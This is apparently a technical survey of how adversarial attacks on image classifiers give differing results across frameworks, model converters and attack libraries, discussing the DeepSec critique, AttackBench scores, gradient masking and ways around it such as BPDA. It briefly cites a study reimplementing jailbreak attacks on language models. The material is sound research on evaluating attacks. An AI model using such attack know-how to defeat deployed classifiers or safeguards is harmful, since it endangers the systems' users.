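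Suppose every fourth pixel in a row is white (255), the rest are black, and the row is shrunk to a quarter of its width with bilinear interpolation. Without antialiasing, each new pixel is the average of the two middle pixels in its group of four, so if the white pixel comes first in each group, the new row is entirely black. With antialiasing, the new row is a grey of about 64. Before any attack begins, the two results already differ by about eight times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

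Few photographs look like that, so the effect on accuracy is much smaller. This effect may have appeared in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. When the developers added ImageNet, they noticed that the same model's clean accuracy differed by up to 0.16%, or eight of their 5,000 test images, between versions of PyTorch and its image library torchvision. They suspected small changes in preprocessing functions such as resizing but did not confirm it, and they fixed the versions at PyTorch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2. They saw nothing similar on their other datasets. These differences arose within PyTorch, so the same effect can appear in a ported model even if the port didn't cause it.

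Eight images is a small difference, but AutoAttack's own randomness changes the score by even less. When Croce and colleagues attacked an ImageNet model with four random seeds, its robust accuracy averaged 25.31% with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. They expected the ranking of the models to stay the same after a change of version.

A change in clean accuracy carries over to robust accuracy, because an image that the model misclassifies without an attack counts against both. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) therefore recomputed the clean and robust accuracy of every ImageNet model they used instead of copying the leaderboard's figures. Their new attack beat AutoAttack on those models by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, which is one to three images out of 5,000. A version change that altered the results on eight images could have hidden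 that gain or produced a false one.

Models and frameworks differ in how they arrange colour channels. Some older models, including the VGG16 that comes with Keras, expect blue, green and red in that order, while most image libraries deliver red first. PyTorch normally stores an image with the channel axis before height and width, and TensorFlow normally puts it last. A program has to transpose the axes to convert between these layouts, because reshaping the array gives the right shape but scrambles the image.

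The layout matters again where the program flattens a stack of feature maps into one vector for a fully connected layer. In VGG16 the stack has 512 channels of 7 × 7 values, or 25,088 numbers. PyTorch lists all 49 values of the first channel, then those of the second. TensorFlow lists the values of all 512 channels at the top-left position, then those at the next position to the right. The next layer's weights fit either vector, but they are correct only for the order used in training unless someone reorders them.

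### Layers that share a name

Padding can shift a network's view of the image without changing any shape. Suppose a convolution has a kernel of width 3 and a stride of 2, and its input is 32 pixels wide. TensorFlow's "SAME" rule asks for an output of width 32/2 = 16 and works out how much padding that takes:

$$(16-1)\times 2+3-32=1$$

TensorFlow adds that one column of zeros on the right. PyTorch users usually write `padding=1`, which adds a column on both sides and gives an output width of

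$$\left\lfloor\frac{32+2-3}{2}\right\rfloor+1=16$$

The two outputs have the same shape, but the windows cover different pixels. Numbering the real pixels from 0 to 31:

| Rule | First window | Second window | Last window |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow "SAME" | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 30 to 32 |
| PyTorch `padding=1` | −1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 29 to 31 |

Every window has moved by one pixel horizontally and vertically. The error grows with depth because one position in a later layer corresponds to several pixels of the image. In a plain stack of five such layers on a 224-pixel image, the shifts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, 31 in total. Image classifiers tolerate some shifting, so clean accuracy may fall only a little.

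To reproduce the PyTorch layer in TensorFlow, a programmer can add one row or column of zeros on every side and then apply the convolution with its own padding turned off. A test can miss the padding difference at some image sizes. If the input is 33 pixels wide, for example, "SAME" also pads one column on each side, so the two frameworks agree.

Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel using statistics collected during training, has a constant that is easy to overlook. In inference it computes

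$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the stored mean and variance of the channel, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $c$ prevents division by zero. PyTorch's default for $c$ is 10⁻⁵, and that of Keras is 10⁻³. If a channel has a stored variance of 0.01, switching from the first constant to the second multiplies the normalised activation by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01+0.00001}{0.01+0.001}}=\sqrt{0.91}\approx 0.954$$

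so it shrinks by about 4.6%. At a variance of 1 the change would be only 0.05%, and at 0.0001 it would be 68%. Channels in the same layer have different variances, so the error alters their proportions and no single factor can correct it. The programmer has to copy the constant along with the weights.

Batch normalisation also behaves differently in training and inference, and the frameworks default to different modes. A newly built PyTorch model is in training mode until the user calls `model.eval()`, whereas a Keras model called directly runs in inference mode by default. If someone ports a Keras model to PyTorch and forgets to call `model.eval()`, the model normalises each image by the mean and variance of the current batch, so its prediction depends on the other images in the batch. Dropout layers also switch off random units, as they do during training.

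In training mode PyTorch also updates the stored statistics on every forward pass, so an attack changes the model while it runs. By default, each pass replaces a tenth of the old average. After 20 steps of PGD, about 88% of the stored average comes from the images under attack. (Keras calls the corresponding setting "momentum" too, but there the number is the share of the old average that survives. PyTorch's 0.1 is 0.9 in Keras.)

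The default settings of activation functions also differ between frameworks. Leaky ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, which by default is 0.01 in PyTorch, 0.2 in TensorFlow's basic function and 0.3 in the Keras layer. An input of −10 therefore becomes −0.1, −2 or −3. GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers, has an exact formula and an approximate one. PyTorch uses the exact formula by default and JAX uses the approximation, but the results differ by less than 0.001. These defaults can change between releases, so it is safer to specify every setting explicitly.

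### Rounding and lower precision

Once preprocessing and layers match, the only remaining difference is rounding. Single-precision numbers carry about seven decimal digits, so two frameworks can get slightly different sums if they add the same terms in a different order. *When AllClose Fails* (2025), a conference paper on round-off error, points out that the outputs of mathematically equivalent implementations can differ by more than the chosen tolerance, and that developers struggle to tell such rounding from a bug.

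Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, provides the best measurement of how much rounding affects predictions. Rane converted four ImageNet classifiers and a text classifier from PyTorch with several tools, prepared the inputs once, and gave every version the same arrays. In 34 conversions that kept strict single precision, no predictions changed on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences, and no logit differed by more than 0.0045. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025) uses 23 models whose outputs agree to within 10⁻⁴ across PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore and ONNX, but this agreement was a condition for including a model, so it doesn't show how often conversions succeed.

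TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models, does not always use strict single precision. By default, it allows TF32, a format that stores fewer digits during multiplication. TF32 changed 9 of one network's 7,854 predictions (0.11%), and half precision changed at most 0.33%.

Converting a model to 8-bit integers changes it much more, effectively producing a different classifier, though its accuracy may barely change. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy, yet 4.07% of its predictions changed, about 320 in all. It misclassified 114 images that the original had classified correctly, but corrected 102 of the original's errors. The other hundred or so moved from one wrong class to another. Even two 8-bit versions made with the same tool disagreed on 3.44% of images when Rane used different samples to set the integer scales.

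Where accuracy held up, most of the changed predictions were ones where the original model had scored its top two classes almost equally. This matters for attacks because an attack that stops at its first success often leaves an image just across the boundary between two classes. A difference too small to change the prediction for any ordinary photograph could change it for such an image. Rane tested only unmodified inputs, so the finding of zero changes in 34 conversions doesn't cover adversarial examples.

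### How often converters go wrong

Rane's finding of no problems in single precision covers five well-known models. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined converter failures more broadly, using a sample of 200 closed issue reports, half about PyTorch's converter to ONNX and half about TensorFlow's. The converter crashed in 56% of the reports, and in 33% it produced a formally valid model that gave wrong results. About three-quarters of the faults were in the stage that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't measure how likely any one conversion is to fail.

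To estimate how often conversion changes a model's outputs, Jajal and colleagues converted 1,761 published models and 3,544 randomly generated networks with each of two converters, and flagged any output that changed by more than 10⁻⁷. About 2,600 conversions of the published models ran, and 20 of them (0.8%) exceeded the threshold. Deviations were far more common among the generated networks, where 320 of the 1,244 that ran (26%) exceeded it, including 220 of the 263 from TensorFlow's converter. Jajal and colleagues report 9% for the generated networks because they divide by all of them, including the majority that never ran.

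The threshold is very strict, so some of the 320 deviations may be ordinary rounding. The largest logit difference in Rane's single-precision conversions was 45,000 times the threshold and changed no prediction. There is also some evidence of real faults. Of the 320 deviating networks, 312 contained a sequence of operations that never appeared in a correctly converted network, although the individual operations were nearly the same in both groups. Testing layers one at a time could therefore miss a fault that occurs only when two or three layers run in sequence.

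After conversion, many users run an optimiser that merges or removes operations to make the model faster, for example by folding batch normalisation into the convolution before it. In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) ran the standard ONNX Optimizer on 130 published models, without changing their format. It crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of them, and 30% of the classification models gave different outputs afterwards. The comparison covered the ranking of the top classes, so the first choice may often have stayed the same. The paper traced the failures to 15 bugs, 14 of them previously unknown.

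Converting a model from one framework to another can also introduce bugs. In *FetaFix*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) warn that these bugs can make a model unusable or much less accurate, and present a tool that locates and repairs them. Jajal and colleagues report that the same group found failures in 10 of 36 such conversions. Louloudakis and Rajan note that the tool handles preprocessing faults, among others. Preprocessing may explain part of the contrast with Rane, who prepared the inputs once and so removed it from the comparison. Someone converting a model for an attack also has to get the preprocessing right.

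Of these converter studies, one also used adversarial examples. In *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models*, Openja, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) trained five kinds of network in Keras and PyTorch and converted them to ONNX and to Core ML, Apple's format. On clean data, converting to ONNX changed no predictions, and converting to Core ML changed at most 0.70%. They then took 1,000 images that the original and the converted copy both classified correctly, attacked the original, and tested the copy on the altered images. The success rates hardly changed for the ONNX copies. For Keras models converted to Core ML, FGSM's success rate rose from 46.1% to 90.5% on one network and from 43.8% to 89.4% on another.

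Openja and colleagues concluded that the Core ML copies were more vulnerable, but they did not find the cause, and the numbers look more like the result of a fault. A second attack, which had fooled the originals on every image, fooled the same two copies on only 90.5% and 89.5%. Both copies were therefore wrong about 90% of the time under either attack, which is the error rate of random guessing on these ten-class datasets. The program may have passed the altered images to Core ML on the wrong scale or in the wrong format, while passing the clean test images correctly.

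### The backward pass

All these studies compare outputs, but a white-box attack also needs the gradient, which the new framework computes with its own code. The framework works backwards through the network, multiplying the derivatives of the individual operations. Some common operations have no derivative at certain points, so the framework's developers had to choose a value to use there.

ReLU, the most common activation, returns the larger of its input and zero. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At zero itself, the value depends on how the programmer wrote it:

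| Code | Gradient at exactly zero |
|---|---|
| built-in ReLU in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | 0 |
| `maximum(x, 0)` in PyTorch or JAX | ½ |
| `maximum(x, 0)` in TensorFlow | 1 |

All the versions of ReLU return the same output for every input, but their gradients can differ where the input is exactly zero. This can matter for images of handwritten digits, which are mostly black. If the black pixels are 0 and the first convolution has no bias, that layer outputs exactly zero over the whole background. An attack without a random start then leaves most of the background unchanged with the built-in ReLU, because its first gradient is zero there, but can alter the background from the first step with `maximum`. A random start removes most of the difference.

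Implementations of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, can also differ in how they assign the gradient when values tie. If a window contains 3, 3, 1 and 0, one implementation sends the whole gradient to the first 3, and another sends half to each. In PyTorch, `max` along an axis sends the gradient to one position, while `amax` divides it among the tied ones. Most ties in practice are between zeros that come out of a ReLU, and for these the choice makes no difference if the ReLU's gradient at zero is 0.

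Clipping is more likely to affect an attack. Suppose a model first clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. Pure black and pure white pixels lie exactly at the edges of that range. PyTorch's `clamp` lets the gradient through at the edge, while JAX's `lax.clamp` blocks it. JAX's more common `jnp.clip` lets half of it through, which gives the same PGD step because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. If the gradient is blocked, PGD can't move a black or white pixel away from the edge unless a random start has already done so.

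Even the same code on the same machine may not give the same gradient twice. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order varies from run to run. In single precision, the order can change the result. For example, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ is 0 when added from left to right, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸, but 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 is 1. If a pixel's gradient is close to zero, a rounding error can flip its sign, and PGD then moves the pixel a full step in the opposite direction. With α = 2/255, two runs can differ by 4/255 in that pixel after one step. The effect is usually small, since a pixel with a tiny gradient has little influence on the loss at that point. Croce and colleagues report that non-deterministic GPU operations did not change accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise, but that test involved no gradients.

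### Equal predictions and gradient masking

Conversion can also remove the gradient. Software built only to run models, such as ONNX Runtime in its usual mode, doesn't return gradients with respect to the input, so a white-box attack stops with an error. It is worse if the attack runs but receives zero gradients, because no error reveals the problem.

A converted model may begin by rounding each pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/255, as happens when a phone version takes 8-bit images. Ordinary test images already consist of such multiples, so rounding leaves them unchanged, and the original and converted models give the same logits on the whole test set. But the rounding function is flat between jumps, so the gradient that reaches the image is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

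In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the attack left the original model with a robust accuracy of 42%. On the rounded copy, the same attack without a random start would give a robust accuracy of 90%, the same as the clean accuracy. But if the attack on the original used steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, its adversarial examples are also multiples of 1/255, so rounding leaves them unchanged and all 480 of them fool the copy.

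Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are not useful to an attack even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. Some defences cause it, deliberately or by accident. Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are generally zero from their leaderboard because standard gradient attacks don't work on them. Porting a model to another framework can also cause gradient masking, even if the model's gradients were useful before.

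Rounding is an extreme example of how two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere but very different slopes, as a ramp and a fine staircase do. Matching predictions are therefore weak evidence that the gradients match, and a port needs a separate test for each. Gradient masking may also arise outside the network itself, for instance if the converted model ends with an added softmax and the loss then clips the probabilities.

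An attacker who knows which operation prevents a useful gradient can work around it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the model unchanged in the forward direction but replaces that operation with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. For rounding, the obvious substitute is to treat the slope as 1. Some frameworks' tools for training 8-bit models already do this, so a model can have a useful gradient in the training framework and lose it when a converter replaces the simulated rounding with real integers.

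## How much do implementations of the same attack disagree?

The differences can be large even for FGSM, a single-step attack that needs only a few lines of code. The best-known case is DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, rewrote 16 attacks and 13 defences in PyTorch 0.4 to share one interface, and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, compared four of the attacks with other implementations or with earlier results and found that DeepSec's versions of all four were too weak.

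| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | earlier published result |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | earlier published result |

The rates are shares of the attacked images. FGSM, BIM (the Basic Iterative Method) and PGD had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, and here it could alter up to a tenth of each image's pixels.

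The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both programs attacked the same trained model. DeepSec's FGSM failed on 69.6% of the images and Carlini's failed on 34%, so DeepSec made the model look about twice as robust to this attack as it was. For BIM and PGD, the 100% comes from Mądry and colleagues, who attacked a different network, so the difference between models could explain part of those two gaps.

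DeepSec reports no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published 30.4% is therefore typical for that code, and a rerun would have confirmed it. Carlini's 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The spread across FGSM runs is also suspicious, because FGSM has no random step and should produce the same altered images whenever it attacks the same model with the same originals. Even drawing 1,000 new test images for every run would give a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so something else must have varied. Dropout left on during the attack might be the cause, but Carlini doesn't name one. If DeepSec's other attacks varied as much as FGSM, the 6.8-point difference between its BIM and PGD results could be due to chance, since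 two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points to rule that out.

### Coding fault or framework effect?

CleverHans supported only TensorFlow at the time, so checking DeepSec against it required copying DeepSec's PyTorch model into TensorFlow. An unfinished draft of Carlini's critique describes this check for FGSM. Carlini loaded DeepSec's trained weights into a TensorFlow model and confirmed that the two models gave the same class with the same confidence for every training and test image. CleverHans's FGSM then made the TensorFlow copy misclassify 61% of the images. When Carlini fed the altered images to the original PyTorch model, it also misclassified 61%.

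The adversarial examples that DeepSec missed therefore did exist for the PyTorch model, and the conversion had not created them. The experiment did not compare the two frameworks' gradients directly, so a fault in PyTorch itself remains theoretically possible. But DeepSec had trained the model with PyTorch's gradients, and the model could hardly have learned to recognise digits if those had been badly wrong. The fault was almost certainly in the attack code, though Carlini writes in the draft that he could not find it.

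The draft also lists places where the DeepSec paper and its code disagree. For a version of FGSM with a random first step, the paper gives ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, while the code's instructions suggest 0.1 and 0.5. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change, the paper gives a pixel range of −0.5 to 0.5, but the code correctly uses 0 to 1. The code also does five rounds of binary search where the original does ten. The paper doesn't mention this change, though Carlini thought it often matters little. For the gradient attacks, the paper leaves out the number of iterations. A programmer who ported these attacks from the paper would have implemented different attacks from the ones that produced its results.

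Carlini examined only one defence, PGD adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that PGD has altered. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on altered images only, for 83 epochs, or passes through the data. DeepSec used a smaller network, mixed in unaltered images and stopped after 20 epochs. It concluded that a simpler form of adversarial training worked better, contrary to earlier results, and Carlini suspects that these three changes are the reason. Unlike a weak attack, which only makes a model look more robust than it is, poor training may actually make the model less robust.

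Carlini examined five of DeepSec's implementations and found at least one significant flaw in each. The other 12 attacks and 12 defences may or may not have had similar problems.

Carlini recommends comparing every rewritten attack with existing code. DeepSec did not do this, although CleverHans was available. A similar check helped *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote published attacks on language models from their papers. For the six attacks with the largest gaps, a further round of corrections cut the mean shortfall in success rate from 16.2 to 7.6 percentage points.

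### Faults in DeepSec's experimental design

DeepSec's comparison of defences would have been flawed even if its code had been correct. DeepSec generated adversarial examples against an undefended model, then tested each defended model on them. This measures how well the examples transfer between models, not how well a defence resists an attacker who can use the defended model's own gradients.

They also replayed only the images that had fooled the undefended model, so the denominator changed from attack to attack. LLC is a one-step attack that pushes an image toward the class the model assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC is its many-step version. Against the model with PGD adversarial training, LLC appeared to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC only 16.3%. But LLC had fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images, so its 39% is about 52 images. ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000, so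 its 16.3% is 163 images. They didn't test the other 866 LLC images on the defended model, so the two percentages can't be compared, and ILLC is the stronger attack.

DeepSec then averaged robust accuracy over attacks. A defence that completely stops nine attacks and always fails against a tenth averages 90%, but an attacker would use the tenth. The average also mixed threat models. About 50% of it came from ℓ∞ attacks, 45% from ℓ2 attacks and 5% from ℓ0 attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels.

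Some of the budgets were too large to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10 the main ones were 0.1 and 0.2, three and six times the usual value. Elsewhere the budgets included 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, and 0.6. One MNIST attack succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Success should never fall as the budget grows, because an attacker allowed to change a pixel by 0.6 can also change it by only 0.2. Such a drop is a warning sign that is easy to check for in a port without a reference implementation.

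Carlini raised the replay problem in February 2019 in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, an issue on DeepSec's GitHub page. The platform's developers replied that their paper had from the start covered only attackers who know the model but not the defence. They argued that an attack adapted to a defence depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptation is the best one. They added that users could run the attacks on most of the defended models by replacing the model file.

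The first argument is partly right, since no evaluation can include every possible attack. But even an unadapted white-box attack requires the defended model's gradients, and DeepSec's published comparison did not use them. Carlini accepted that a study of transfer could be useful and asked the developers to describe the comparison that way in the abstract and conclusions. By then, according to Carlini, a speaker at another security conference had already cited DeepSec as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

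The reply addressed only the design, not the coding faults. In a note now included in DeepSec's instructions, the developers say they have reconstructed all the code for readability and adaptability, but they don't mention correcting the attacks. The repository's last recorded change was on 21 May 2019, according to ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* entry.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

Carlini picked out a handful of programs from a single platform, DeepSec. AttackBench (Cinà et al., AAAI 2025) is a much broader comparison, covering 102 implementations from six libraries and the inventors' own code. It uses five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 experiments, but the ones it itemises, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, add up to 650.

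AttackBench runs all its models in PyTorch and counts each attack's queries through PyTorch hooks, so the framework never varies. The benchmark compares how different programmers wrote the same attack and which default settings they chose.

The benchmark allows each implementation at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps, since each forward and each backward pass counts as one query. After that, it returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish running but makes no further progress. Cinà and colleagues kept each library's default settings, apart from adjustments to fit the cap.

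A search over perturbation budgets allows fixed-budget attacks to be compared with attacks that look for the smallest change. It tries a budget, halves it if the attack succeeds and doubles it if the attack fails, then narrows down to the smallest budget that works. Ten trials share the 2,000 queries, leaving about 100 gradient steps each.

The result is a curve $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$, the robust accuracy that attack $a$ leaves at each budget ε. Cinà and colleagues also combine all the attacks into an ideal attack, $a^\star$, by taking the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. An attack's optimality on one model is

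$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_{a^\star}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

where $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image. An attack that always matches the ideal scores 100%, and one that breaks no correctly classified image within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0%. The figure used for the rankings is the average over models.

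Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the ideal attack breaks them with ℓ∞ changes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in units of 1/255. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 4, and the area under the ideal curve is the average distance, 2.5. A second attack needs twice as much for each image: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Within the limit of 4, its area is (2 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.5, so its optimality is

$$\frac{4-3.5}{4-2.5}\approx 33\%$$

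At the common budget of 8/255, both attacks succeed on all four images, so robust accuracy is 0% under both. A drop in optimality therefore can't be converted into percentage points of robust accuracy.

The score also depends heavily on the hardest image. If the model had a fifth image for which the ideal attack needs a change of 40, $\varepsilon_0$ would rise to 40. The second attack's optimality would then rise to (40 − 12)/(40 − 10), or 93%, although it would still need twice the necessary change for every image. Scores are therefore best for comparing implementations on the same model.

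### Where implementations agree and where they differ

FGSM, the attack that went wrong in DeepSec, gives consistent results in the established libraries. The extended version of Cinà and colleagues' paper lists scores for each CIFAR-10 model separately. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the FGSM implementations in Foolbox, ART, CleverHans, Torchattacks and DeepRobust (another PyTorch attack library) agree to a tenth of a point on all five models.

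With PGD there is more for programmers to decide, and the scores spread out:

| CIFAR-10 model | AdvLib | Foolbox | Torchattacks | DeepRobust | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.9% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 77.4% |
| Certified defence | 94.2% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 81.9% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
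| Adversarial training with added data | 95.9% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 96.8% |

These are optimality scores for ℓ∞ PGD. AdvLib is a PyTorch library maintained by one of AttackBench's developers. It leads ART by almost 20 points on the undefended model, but ART has the highest score on two of the other models. The ranking of the libraries therefore depends on the model, even for a single attack and norm.

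Default step sizes probably explain much of this pattern. Torchattacks uses a default step of 2/255 whatever the budget. The ideal attack fools the undefended model on every image with changes of at most about 3.5/255, so many of the budgets tried in the search are smaller than one step, and PGD jumps from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Fooling the model trained with adversarial training and added data takes changes of up to about 64/255, so the same step is small enough. If this explanation is right, setting the same suitable step size in every library would shrink the gaps.

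How much two implementations disagree can depend as much on the norm as on the model. FMN is a fast attack that searches for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification. Under ℓ∞, Foolbox's version scored within 0.1 points of the original on all five models. Under ℓ2, Foolbox's version averaged about 54% and the original about 89%. A comparison under ℓ∞ alone would have missed this gap.

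Under ℓ2, DeepRobust's PGD hardly worked on the model with added data. Its success rate was 9.5% even with no limit on the size of the change. AttackBench calculates this rate over the whole test set, so 7.6 points of it came from images the model already got wrong. The PGD implementations in Torchattacks, ART, Foolbox and AdvLib all reached at least 99.9%.

### The fall of APGD from 90.9% to 26%

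The largest disagreement that Cinà and colleagues discuss in detail concerns APGD on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm. The original implementation has an optimality of 90.9%, and ART's has 26%. They found in the code that ART runs the attack from five random starting points by default, whereas the original and AdvLib use one. The extra restarts use more queries on each perturbation budget, so the search reaches the query cap before it has tried smaller budgets.

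This explanation depends on AttackBench's query cap. Without a cap, four more restarts of the same length can't make the attack weaker if the program keeps the best result. Someone who runs ART's APGD once at a fixed perturbation budget can therefore benefit from the extra restarts that AttackBench penalises.

It also doesn't seem to explain the whole fall. On the undefended model, ART's APGD scored only 12% under ℓ1 but 95.8% under ℓ2 and 93.2% under ℓ∞, with the same query cap and, if the defaults were the same, five restarts each time, so something specific to ℓ1 is probably involved. One candidate is the size and direction of the step, since ART's PGD spread its ℓ1 steps over all the pixels instead of concentrating them on the most useful one. Cinà and colleagues do not report whether ART's APGD had the same weakness.

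The 90.9% figure is for APGD-ℓ1, a later variant designed for the ℓ1 norm. The ordinary APGD in AdvLib averages about 81% over the five models, so a fairer comparison is between 81% and 26%. That gap is still very large, but part of the difference between 90.9% and 26% comes from comparing two different algorithms.

### When the rewrite scores higher than the original

A reimplemented attack can also outperform the original. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97% under ℓ∞, compared with 36.2% and 39.1% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default.

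The ℓ2 figures need checking because they conflict with the paper's table of the best attacks, which lists the original together with AdvLib's version at 95.9%. The ℓ∞ figures have no such conflict, but the choice of loss seems unlikely to explain a 58-point gap. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the same two implementations were close, with the original averaging 97.5% and the other about 96%. Croce and Hein likewise found cross-entropy a little stronger than DLR on a model with moderate logits. The four ImageNet models might be unusual in this respect, or the original code might have had some other problem. Rerunning both programs with the same loss would show whether the loss explains the gap.

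The inventors' code isn't necessarily the strongest version of an attack. If a port finds valid adversarial examples that the original misses, the difference may come from a weakness in the original.

### Attacks that do nothing, and attacks that crash

In the main experiments, Torchattacks's APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, the share of images that the model misclassified without any attack. An evaluator who saw only this result might have concluded that the model was extremely robust. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time instead of 128, the same code matched the original, with an average optimality of 98.5%. They don't explain why the batch size made such a difference.

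In the same row of the table, the idle attack has an optimality of 66% under ℓ∞. The formula should give 0%, because the attack broke no image that the model had classified correctly. DeepRobust's ℓ2 PGD likewise has an implausible optimality of 67.6% on the model with added data, where it barely worked. For an attack that fails on most images, the success rate without a budget limit is therefore safer to use than optimality. That rate should be 100% for any working gradient attack, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with a different one.

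Some implementations give correct results but waste queries. Certain versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack and of FAB, another attack that searches for the smallest adversarial change, compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient in one backward pass. Each step then takes two passes, one forward and one backward, instead of three, so a cap of 2,000 queries allows 1,000 steps instead of 666. The two versions differ in strength only because of this cap.

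Cinà and colleagues also found outright crashes:

- The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, stops with an error if even one starting image fails to fool the model.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes, because it looks for a class that doesn't exist.
- Foolbox's FMN goes out of bounds during the projection step under the ℓ0 norm.

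Only AdvLib lets the user set a separate budget for each image in a batch. This is necessary for searching many images at once for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each.

These results apply to the versions that Cinà and colleagues tested, and library developers may have fixed some of the faults since. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes its online leaderboard as continuously updated, but the AttackBench website still gives the same totals as the paper, so it shows no sign of newer attacks or library versions.

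## Are models from one framework more robust than models from another?

No study has shown that models from one framework are more robust than models from another. Researchers have ranked frameworks several times by how well their models withstand attack, and the rankings changed with the architecture, the attack and the choice of frameworks. Most of these researchers attacked only one trained model per framework, so they couldn't tell an effect of the framework from random variation between training runs.

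### Rankings that change with the architecture

In an early comparison, Guo, Xie and colleagues (*An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms*, 2018) trained four image classifiers in each of TensorFlow, Theano and Torch, a predecessor of PyTorch. Two were small networks for the handwritten digits of MNIST (LeNet-1 and LeNet-5), and two were larger networks for CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20 and VGG-16). For each dataset, they chose 1,000 images that every model classified correctly and attacked them with Foolbox, repeating each attack ten times. Torch produced the most robust LeNet-1, Theano the most robust LeNet-5, and TensorFlow the most robust ResNet-20 and VGG-16.

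Only FGSM and an attack that changes a single pixel contributed to this ranking. The third attack, the Boundary Attack, starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while the model still misclassifies it. With no limit on the size of the change, it succeeded on every image in every framework, so its success rate could not be used to rank them.

Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison with TensorFlow, PyTorch, Microsoft's CNTK and Apache's MXNet in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They found the CNTK models most robust on three of the four architectures, while the PyTorch and MXNet models tended to be more vulnerable. Chance could produce this result, although it looks more consistent than the one from 2018. If the four frameworks were equally robust and the winner on each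 architecture were random, one framework would still win on at least three of the four in about 20% of such studies.

Both papers rank the frameworks by an indicator that hides the size of the gaps. For each attack, it rescales a model's success rate $S$ to

$$P=\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

where $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rates among the frameworks, and then adds up the results for all attacks. Success rates of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% become 0, ½ and 1, and so do rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2018, the VGG-16 from Torch scored 2, the worst possible score when the Boundary Attack contributes nothing. This means only that the other two attacks succeeded more often on it than on its rivals.

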